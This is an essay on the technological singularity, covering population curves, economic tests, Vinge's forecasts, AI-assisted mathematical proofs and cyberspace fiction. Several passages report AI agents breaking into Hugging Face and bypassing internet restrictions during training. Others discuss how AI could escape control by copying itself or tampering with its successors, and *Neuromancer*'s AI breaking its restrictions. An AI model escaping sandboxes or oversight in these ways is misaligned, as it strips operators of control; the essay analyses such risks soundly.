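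The forecaster Theodore Modis objects more generally that real growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. He thinks a quantity that has reached the point where Kurzweil expects take-off would grow only about a hundredfold more. Kurzweil accepts S-curves for each paradigm, so the two disagree about whether a new paradigm will always take over when the old one levels off. Kurzweil concedes that computing has an ultimate limit, but calculates that it lies trillions of times beyond what his singularity requires. But physical room for growth doesn't guarantee that engineers will find a way to use it, and the five paradigms provide only four past transitions from which to judge.

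### A million years of population growth

World population is a useful check on the milestone lists because it doesn't depend on which inventions a historian finds important. Kremer (1993) used it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* to test an economic explanation of long-run acceleration.

A larger population contains more potential inventors, and an invention takes the same work to make however many people use it, so technology improves faster when there are more people. For most of history, technology also limited how many people the land could feed, so better technology soon led to a larger population. Together, these two effects make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, as in the hyperbola 10/(10 − t).

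Kremer compared population size with subsequent population growth over 37 periods since 1,000,000 BC. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62% when he gave longer periods more weight, but the relationship hardly changed. Annual growth was below 0.00073% between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. It reached 2% in the 1960s.

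The oldest of these numbers come from archaeology and could be badly wrong. Kremer answered that growth was so slow then that even a large proportional error in the growth rate leaves it close to zero. He also considered whether the compilers had built the acceleration into the data. As far as he could tell, those of his main source held a different theory, in which population jumps after a major invention and then levels off. Three other data sets gave similar results. He found further support by comparing regions that had no technological contact with one another before about 1500. Those with larger initial populations had faster technological change.

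This supports the trend claim much more firmly than a list of milestones does, and it also provides a mechanism. But that mechanism produces acceleration only while better technology leads to more people.

### A curve that reached infinity in 2026

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, had already extrapolated this pattern in the journal *Science* in 1960. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may cope with nature better than a smaller one. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

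N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. In 1960 the bracket equals 66.87. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.79 billion. As t approaches 2026.87, the bracket shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The value 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, although the engineers gave a margin of five and a half years either way.

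The table compares the formula with the population estimates Kremer uses, and with the 2026 figure of about 8.3 billion in TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
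| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1970 | 3.28 billion | 3.69 billion |
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.45 billion |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion |
| 2026 (start of the year) | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion |

The mismatch in the early rows depends partly on whose estimates one uses. The engineers reported a typical error of about 7% on the data they had. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula also fails for the distant past, since it gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

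They probably didn't mean the date seriously. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe people would multiply to infinity, and Kremer presumes that the conclusion was a joke. But the curve forecast the next few decades well. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) notes that in the 1970s and 1980s it came closer than many demographers' projections. As late as 1987, Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

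By then the growth rate had already stopped rising. To stay on the curve, population had to grow by an average of 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. In Kremer's data, actual growth was 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. But population was far enough above the curve that it didn't fall below it until the 1990s. In 1990 the forecast was still 6% too low, so anyone who checked only the total would have concluded that the predicted doomsday date was, if anything, too late. IBTimes UK dates the start of the shortfall to about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still above the curve in 1994.

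The fit broke because better technology stopped producing more people. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and food production had driven the earlier growth by keeping more children alive. Once fewer children died, families had fewer of them, and contraception and the move to cities contributed to the decline. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise, and above a certain income people have fewer children. Prosperity then brings population growth below the old trend, without any war or famine.

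The engineers calculated that halving the birth rate would hold the population steady, and they expected any mechanism for controlling it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. Kremer's historical relationship would imply growth of more than 4% a year at a population of 8.3 billion. The United Nations projection that Origo cites has population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084, which means average growth of less than 0.4% a year until then.

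Alexander (2019), in *1960*, concludes that this slowdown cancelled the singularity, but adds that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. The automated workforce that Chan and colleagues describe would do that. Better technology would again produce more inventors, who would not have to be born and raised. The old population data are relevant to AI because they are evidence that such a loop once accelerated growth over a very long period, but they don't show whether the loop will restart or how fast it would run on computers.

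### Testing for an economic singularity

Even if computing keeps improving as Kurzweil expects, the rest of the economy may not follow. The economist William Nordhaus accepts that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. But people can't eat electronic output, and production still needs labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, therefore asks how easily information can replace other goods and inputs.

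The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. Suppose the elasticity between computers and labour is 1.25 and the price of computing halves. Firms then use about 2.4 times as much computing relative to labour, so their spending on it relative to labour rises by about 19% despite the lower price. As computing keeps getting cheaper, it accounts for a growing share of production, and the economy grows faster. If the elasticity is below 1, the share spent on computing shrinks as it gets cheaper. The slowly improving inputs then limit growth, and further progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference.

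Nordhaus looked for this takeover in both consumption and production. In consumption, it could raise growth only to the information sector's growth rate, so a true singularity would have to come from production. He compared price and spending changes across 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share of total spending, which suggests an elasticity below 1.

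For production, Nordhaus modelled how an economy would approach a singularity. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, describes a typical run, with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more effective each year. Capital gradually takes a larger share of income and growth accelerates, even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Nordhaus derived six signs from the model and checked them against economic data.

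| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising by about half a percentage point a year, so about a century away |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Outside computing, their prices fell fairly slowly |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
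| Information technology comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would need more than a century |
| Wage growth speeds up, as each worker has more capital to work with | It was slowing |

Four of the six signs failed, and the other two put a singularity a hundred years or more away. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". He first circulated the paper in 2015 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021.

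The tests are a strong argument against the view that cheap computing had already put the economy on a runaway path by the mid-2010s. They are weaker as a forecast, because the consumption data end in 2012 and the elasticity they imply describes computers that could replace only some kinds of work. Nordhaus thinks productivity would accelerate greatly if computers could do anything a person can. He criticises the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon for expecting such computers in 1965 but predicting only a steady rise in productivity. If AI becomes a close substitute for most labour, the elasticity will change, and a trend line fitted to the earlier decades won't predict that change.

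### Vinge's dates

Forecasts of superhuman machines have a poor record. I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In March 1993 Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

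Vinge's central forecast was too early. The thirty years he allowed ended in March 2023, and by then no machine had surpassed people in general, though some had at particular tasks such as chess. In 2026, Chan and colleagues still treat AI systems that match experts across all of AI research as a future development.

He allowed that software could cause a delay. He expected its development to involve many false starts, and thought that thinking machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines of the day might have been ten billion times too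 weak.

Vinge wrote that if that minority was right, there might never be a singularity, and hardware progress would begin to stall in the early 2000s. Nordhaus found that the speed of individual chips may have grown more slowly in the decade before his paper, but that parallel machines, cloud computing and better software seemed to have made up for it in many applications. The general levelling-off that Vinge described had not appeared by then, and 2030, his outer limit for the singularity, is still about four years away.

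## The singularity as a limit on prediction and a change that cannot be undone

Vinge's dates for the singularity were estimates of when superhuman minds would arrive. His larger claim was that nobody could foresee what would happen after that. Ulam recorded a different idea, that human affairs could not go on as before. A change can be unpredictable or irreversible without being both. If a large asteroid were on course to hit the Earth, astronomers could calculate the date of the impact, but the catastrophe would be irreversible. An election can surprise everyone, and voters can reverse the result a few years later.

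### Minds that forecasters cannot model

In his 1993 essay, Vinge compared human thought with natural selection. Animals can adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out every variation in the real world. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations much faster still, making the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

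Forecasts would then fail because they rely on a model of whoever is going to act. A general guesses the enemy's next move by asking what she would do in his place, which works as long as both can think of roughly the same options. If the most important decisions come from minds that can think of options she can't, her model may not include the one they choose. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because their work was to imagine the future in detail. He wrote that they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed millions of years away, but now even interplanetary ones seemed to lie behind the wall.

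The argument is weaker for a mind that is merely fast. Vinge called a human-level mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman". At a million times human speed, it would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds. People couldn't keep up with it, but given enough time they could reach the same results. A "strongly superhuman" mind would think better as well as faster. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would ever arrive at a human insight. His claim of unknowability concerns minds of this second type. The results of a fast human-level mind would still be hard to predict, just as nobody in the year 1026 could have listed the inventions that people would make over the next thousand years.

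### What a weaker chess player can foresee

Chess is a useful test of the argument, because players routinely face opponents who are better than they are. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above her opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The weaker player can therefore be nearly certain of the result before the game starts. But he can't predict all the moves. If he could name the stronger player's choice in every position, he could play those moves himself and would be just as strong. He will still guess many of them correctly, since some are forced and others are obvious, but he will tend to miss the ones that decide the game.

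A player's forecast that a stronger opponent will beat him depends on knowing that she wants to win. If she has secretly decided to let him win, he can't predict the result from her strength. Forecasts about superhuman AI have the same weakness, because a system that reliably gets what it aims at is predictable only to people who know its aims. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a well-known forecast of this kind, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* retells. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem. Bostrom can make this forecast without knowing how the AI would do it, because he assumes only that more computing power helps with a hard problem and that the AI's goal includes no stopping point.

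The rules also limit what a stronger player can do. At noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a mind on Earth would need at least six minutes to learn of an event on Mars and affect anything there in response. If present physics is right about such limits, they apply to every mind, but they rule out few of the possibilities people most want to know about.

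Competition also makes some prediction possible. If several superhuman systems compete for energy and hardware, those that put more effort into acquiring them will probably end up with more, whatever else they value. This reasoning does not apply if one system has no rivals, or if the rivals can make agreements that bind them all.

So Vinge's wall isn't completely opaque, and he didn't treat it that way. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes, and he imagined human-level minds surviving as specialised parts of larger ones. People may be able to foresee limits and some outcomes, but not the methods, the inventions or the timing. That is still a serious problem for anyone who has to prepare, because they don't know which developments to guard against.

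### The objection that every era was blind

A sceptic can reply that unforeseeable futures are not new. A farmer in 1500 could not foresee antibiotics, nuclear weapons or the Internet. If a singularity is just a future that people cannot foresee, there has been one every few generations. It also never arrives, because each generation can see a few decades ahead, so the limit keeps moving forward.

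Vinge's defenders can answer that human minds made all those earlier changes. The farmer could safely have assumed that people in 2000 would want food, respect and safety for their children, and that they would still fight over land. Those people could also have explained their inventions to him. With some schooling, he could have understood antibiotics without being any more intelligent.

The first half of this answer is weaker than it seems, because knowing that future actors will be human doesn't make them predictable. The 1960 formula for world population predicted the growth of a human population, and it still failed when birth rates fell.

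The second half is stronger. Earlier generations failed to foresee new technology, but they could understand it once someone explained it. It would be new if a strongly superhuman mind produced results that no person could ever follow. Mathematicians faced a mild version of this problem in autumn 2026.

### Proofs that people can trust before they understand them

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the inputs at which a certain function equals zero. The hypothesis is that all of these inputs, apart from a known series of trivial cases, lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes stays as close as possible to the formula that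 estimates it. Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step of an argument follows from earlier ones.

The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematicians and programmers who work with Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They confirmed four things:

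1. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts had already examined, is correct.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

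Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes and that one of the checking programs checked it in three and a quarter minutes. The definition of the hypothesis is a single short formula, and a person who understands it and trusts the checkers has good reason to believe the theorem without reading any of the proof's 17 million lines. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm a checkmate that they would never have found.

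Nobody fully understood the proof when the checkers accepted it. Alpöge warned in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". By contrast, mathematicians had understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, long before a computer had fully checked one. Claude completed the first such check by writing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, Anthropic reported. After computers had confirmed the machine-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians were still working through a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

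Forecasters did about as well as the weaker chess player. Most mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, so the conclusion surprised few of them, but the timing was unexpected. In August, Anthropic had announced that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had produced a lesser result in the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of the year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, which include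 the Riemann Hypothesis.

In another case, even the conclusion was unknown beforehand. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which would be a mathematical singularity. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company had assigned some groups of AI agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, so it didn't have to guess which was true. The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

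Outsiders have not been able to confirm all of that autumn's claims to the same standard. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the argument in its paper, so a mathematician who studies the paper may be learning a different argument from the one the computer checked. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, notes that the Navier–Stokes result has not yet been verified with the same confidence as the Riemann proof. Even for the Riemann proof, the Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay, and its president told the BBC that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof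 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Claim | Announced by | Status in the latest reports, up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | Outside specialists certified statement and proof (Lean and Mathlib communities). No decision on the prize |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean accepts the proof, but code and paper differ. The Clay institute called the problem "apparently" settled (Hindustan Times) |
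| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November | Outsiders could not fully check it, because the release lacked a data file for a key step (Hindustan Times) |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics | OpenAI, 26 October | OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it (Hindustan Times) |

These results fall well short of Vinge's strongly superhuman mind. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis himself and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the Navier–Stokes proof drew heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that reaches infinite speed. Their method required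 an irregular outside force, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth.

People may also catch up. Calegari wrote that work on the Riemann Hypothesis could now begin, and Alpöge expects most of his argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. That would fit Kurzweil's view that the incomprehension is temporary. How long it lasts depends on whether people can explain results as fast as machines produce them. Two weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that mathematicians had learned little from it. In October, OpenAI released 706 more results at once.

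People can therefore trust a result without understanding it or having predicted it. This is only partly reassuring about the limit on prediction. Lean can check whether a proof is valid because mathematicians can state exactly what they want proved, but nobody can state as a theorem that a new drug is safe or that an AI system's plan will leave people in charge. Even a perfect checker works only on results that already exist, so it can't predict what the next one will be or when it will come.

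### Four ways a change could become permanent

Surprise alone does little lasting harm if people can correct course afterwards. They might be unable to because they have died out, lost control of AI systems for good, or come to depend on AI too heavily to give it up, or because someone has fixed society's values or institutions in place.

Extinction is permanent, but humanity could recover from a collapse that left survivors. Ten thousand people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would reach today's world population in about 1,400 years. A sufficiently deadly engineered virus could cause extinction without an intelligence explosion or any AI, but an explosion could raise the risk by leaving less time to prepare. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to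 each recipient.

A loss of control lasts only as long as the AI can prevent people from regaining it. Operators can normally retrain a system that misbehaves or switch it off. Chan and colleagues describe two ways operators might lose that ability. The system might keep running on machines outside their control, or tamper with the development of its successors so that they misbehave too. As people do less of the research, they may also lose the expertise needed to notice the problem.

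Vinge thought that confining a superhuman mind was impractical. He imagined a person locked in a house with only a limited data connection to jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely work out an escape within a few years of his own time, and three of those years would be about a minute and a half for the jailers. The argument assumes that information can get out. The jailers could cut the connection, but then the prisoner would be of no use to them, so they have a reason to keep it open.

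People could lose control of an AI without an intelligence explosion, just as a computer worm needs no intelligence to spread beyond its author's control. But people eventually clean up worms. To stay out of control permanently, an AI would need a lasting advantage over everyone trying to stop it, including people with AI systems of their own. An intelligence explosion is the most direct way to gain that advantage. Chan and colleagues note that in largely digital fields such as computer security, AI may speed up defence as much as attack, which would make the advantage harder to keep.

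Values and institutions have so far never stayed fixed for long. Rulers die, soldiers and officials refuse orders, and foreign rivals overtake a state that stagnates. A permanent regime would have to remove all of these sources of change. AI systems don't age, and a copy can carry the same instructions indefinitely. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key functions of the state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Ordinary progress in AI could be enough for this. An intelligence explosion would matter more for removing foreign rivals, which is harder, because a state might use it to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. If the technology spread quickly to other countries, those rivals would remain. Permanence would be dangerous even if the fixed values weren't cruel, because a society that can't change its values can't correct mistakes in them.

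Dependence becomes permanent in a more ordinary way, because going back would cause too much hardship at each point. Farming is probably the oldest example. It fed far more people than hunting and gathering could, so once populations had grown, most people would have starved if everyone had returned to the old way of life. AI could become similarly hard to give up if hospitals, power grids and tax offices came to rely on it and the people who once did the work retired without training successors. This could happen without an intelligence explosion or a superhuman mind, and slow adoption might even entrench the dependence more deeply, since each step would look harmless. This dependence is also the least absolute of the four, because people willing to endure the hardship could rebuild the old skills over decades, provided they still controlled the decision.

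### The training pauses of 2026

Whether people can still interrupt AI development is partly an empirical question, and in 2026 two leading companies interrupted some of theirs. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), it also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run (a form of training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

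OpenAI went further in September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It told the Associated Press that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

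The pauses are good evidence that, in 2026, staff could still stop these systems and managers were sometimes willing to accept the delay. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could stop AI progress as a whole, because each company chose what to pause and when to resume. OpenAI began training the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August, the day the hold on its largest run ended, and the proof was finished eight days later.

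The pauses also didn't test Vinge's main reason for thinking that nobody could prevent the singularity, which was that a ban only helps someone else get there first. Chalmers heard the same argument at West Point. A company loses little of its lead in a pause of a few weeks, so the pauses don't show what it would do if stopping meant falling permanently behind. Nor do they show whether anyone could shut down a system that had copied itself elsewhere, because the companies were stopping work on their own computers. And a pause in training can't recall a model whose parameters thousands of people have already downloaded.

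## The singularity as an event in cyberspace

Turning off one computer will not stop a program that runs on thousands of other people's machines. Science fiction took up this problem in the early 1980s, in the stories that introduced readers to cyberspace, and Vinge wrote one of the first. His network claim, that connected computers and their users will together form a superhuman intelligence, grew out of the same ideas.

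### Two stories about minds in a network

Vinge published the novella *True Names* in 1981, although the reviewer Leggiere says he wrote it in 1979. Its hackers meet in a shared virtual world called the Other Plane, where programs appear as spells. They hide their legal names because anyone who learns a hacker's "true name" can force him to obey. When federal agents discover the legal name of a hacker called Mr. Slippery, they make him hunt for the Mailman, a stranger who is taking over databases and answers messages only after a long delay.

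The Mailman is a security program that the National Security Agency left running by mistake. It slowly became more capable inside the network, and it delayed its replies because it couldn't imitate a person in real time. To defeat it, Mr. Slippery and an ally, Erythrina, take over computing power around the world. In a passage quoted by the website SciFi Mind, this gives them "a sensory bandwidth thousands of times normal", and they hear ten million phone conversations at once. The story therefore has both a program that escapes its makers' control and people who become superhuman through a network. At the end, Erythrina, an old woman whose mind is failing, is moving her personality into what remains of the Mailman.

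Vinge had already written about amplified minds in "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), in which government scientists connect a chimpanzee to a computer and accidentally give it access to everything in the main federal databank. In a passage from a 1987 collection, quoted by Leggiere, Vinge recalled that he had tried a "straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Salon (1999) reports that a friend of Vinge's thought *True Names* "too far out" when it appeared but "really too conventional" when she reread it four years later.

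William Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in his story "Burning Chrome", published in the July 1982 issue of *Omni*. Six months later the same magazine printed Vinge's piece on the singularity. Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) made the word famous and described cyberspace as a "consensual hallucination", a picture of the world's data that users enter with their minds. In it, an AI hires a hacker to help it break the restrictions its makers built into it. It then merges with a second AI, and the combined mind extends through the whole network. The AIs in these two stories become powerful mainly by reaching more of the network, whereas Good's machine does so by designing a better machine.

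### Cyberspace at a NASA symposium

By 1993 engineers had adopted the word "cyberspace". The symposium where Vinge presented his essay was subtitled "Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering in the Era of Cyberspace". According to NASA's catalogue record, *Vision 21*, the event was meant to encourage the interdisciplinary thinking that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. In the full proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), most speakers used "cyberspace" for virtual reality, computer graphics and remote control. Carol Stoker, for example, had helped to explore Antarctic waters in 1992 with a remotely operated underwater vehicle, and she proposed exploring Mars in a similar way. The operator would see through a rover's cameras and move it by moving her own body. Stoker called this an alternative to AI, because a human intelligence would do the work.

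The subtitle alone is therefore weak evidence that people connected cyberspace with the singularity. A workshop that the roboticist Hans Moravec led on the second day is stronger evidence. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) described minds that live entirely in computation.

Moravec starts with a person in a harness that controls everything she senses and measures everything she does. The harness can make her seem to be where a distant robot is, or in a simulated place that doesn't exist. As her body ages, electronics could take over from her muscles and sense organs, and then piece by piece from her brain, until nothing biological remained, though her thoughts would continue. Her mind could then move between computers as a program does. Moravec thought she would still need a simulated body, since people in sensory-deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. A chess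 program doesn't need one because it works only with positions and moves, and he called it "a mind without a body".

Moravec imagines a distant future in which robots have turned the inhabited part of the universe into computers, and programs trade their work for memory and computing time. Human minds do badly there because they waste resources on simulating bodies and on turning data into familiar objects, such as books or treasure chests. He compares them to someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, they would drop the simulated body and then replace their own mental processes with programs bought from the AIs, until nothing recognisably human remained.

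He also estimated how many people such a cyberspace could hold. A person and her immediate surroundings might take up 10¹⁸ bits, so a city of a million would need 10²⁴. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the 10⁵⁶ atoms he assigned to the solar system would hold 10⁵⁴ bits, enough for 10³⁰ such cities. This calculation shows that storage would not be the constraint, but not whether anyone could build such a system or whether the copy would be the same person.

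Moravec's audience challenged his assumption that these minds would keep competing. According to NASA's notes of the workshop, participants wondered whether practically immortal beings would retain any survival instinct, and whether they would stay separate, merge into "one giant thought process" or become bogged down in bureaucracy. In a panel discussion, Myron Krueger, a founder of virtual reality, suspected that computers would cooperate and then stagnate unless people programmed competition into them. Moravec replied that the companies that expand most come to dominate, so evolution would favour competition whatever the machines wanted. Vinge added that the makers of the first successful robots would probably want them to compete, but he pointed out that bacteria exchange genes and so compete very differently from animals. Thus, as in Hanson and Yudkowsky's later debate, whether cyberspace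 would contain one mind or an economy of many depended on how freely its inhabitants shared what they learned.

### Vinge's case for intelligence amplification

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Two of them, AI by itself and biological improvement of the human brain, need no network. The other two combine people with computers, either in a large network that might "wake up" or through links so close that the user counts as superhuman. Vinge called work on these two routes intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone.

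His main reason was that evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans, so adding to a working mind should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then building one. He also thought the process was well under way, since every improvement in how people find and share information raises their abilities above the natural level. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good computer could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. As a biological precedent, he cited Lynn Margulis's argument that partnerships between organisms are a great driving force in evolution, which suggests that new forms of life may grow out of cooperation with older ones.

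Vinge considered direct connections to the brain as the closest link between people and computers. He thought even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who would otherwise have to choose from menus. At five bits a character, that is about 200 words a minute, slightly faster than ordinary speech. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely, and scientists would first have to understand the fine structure of vision. Adding a new channel without taking over an existing one would be even harder. He suggested experimenting with animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection.

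More bandwidth doesn't necessarily make anyone more intelligent. A person who receives a million bits a second still has to work out what they mean, and the data nearly overwhelms Vinge's heroes in *True Names*. The computer would have to do some of the thinking and return results that the person could use. It's also unclear when such a person would count as superhuman. Anyone with a calculator is superhuman at long division, so the claim is interesting only if the improvement covers most kinds of thinking.

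For the network route, Vinge proposed software that would treat a group of people as a "combination organism", keeping their attention on the problem and separating each member's expertise from their ego. He thought something similar already existed on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. In the version of the essay that NASA published, he wrote that computer systems would collapse under their own complexity if administrators could not draw on this "group mind", and that the Internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list and might lead to the singularity first. If enough everyday objects contained networked computers, he thought, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened".

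Usenet shows that a network can answer questions that most of its members could not answer individually. This does not mean the network itself understands anything, because it may only have found one expert who supplied the answer. Finding an expert is useful, but the answer is then limited to what some member already knows or can work out. A superhuman network would have to combine partial knowledge into results that no member could reach alone.

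Vinge proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers, because such teams might play better than either alone. For some years they did. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against a field that included strong grandmasters with computer help. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little. This fits Moravec's picture of the diver among the dolphins, in which the human eventually slows the team down. But chess has fixed rules and one agreed goal, and people may remain useful for longer where someone has to decide what is worth doing.

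Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer path, but ended up unsure. He thought it could create "a rather sinister elite" of enhanced people, whose brains would still carry millions of years of evolved hostility towards competitors. A mind designed from scratch might be kinder. He also doubted that enhanced people would remain themselves. If minds could exchange thoughts at high bandwidth, copy parts of themselves and merge, a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Users would then no longer be clearly separate from the network.

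### The global brain

Vinge wanted people to use the Internet deliberately as a thinking tool, but he didn't explain how it might learn. Global brain theorists, working in a separate tradition, tried to explain this.

The idea's best-known forerunner is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. From the 1920s he wrote about the noosphere, a layer of thought that surrounds the Earth as the biosphere does. He believed that growing populations and better communication were drawing human minds together, and that they would finally converge at the Omega Point. His argument was partly religious, and it offered no mechanism that anyone could build or test.

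In the 1990s, the Belgian cybernetician Francis Heylighen replaced the religious part with a learning rule. In a brain, connections between neurons tend to grow stronger when the neurons are active together. Heylighen proposed that links between web pages should also grow stronger with use. Each time someone follows a link from page A to page B, the link gains weight and moves up the list that later visitors see. If the reader goes on from B to C, a direct link from A to C also gains some weight, so the web can create links that no author wrote. Unused links fade. Over time, the paths of many readers would build a shared memory, and a search program could follow the strongest links to find related ideas.

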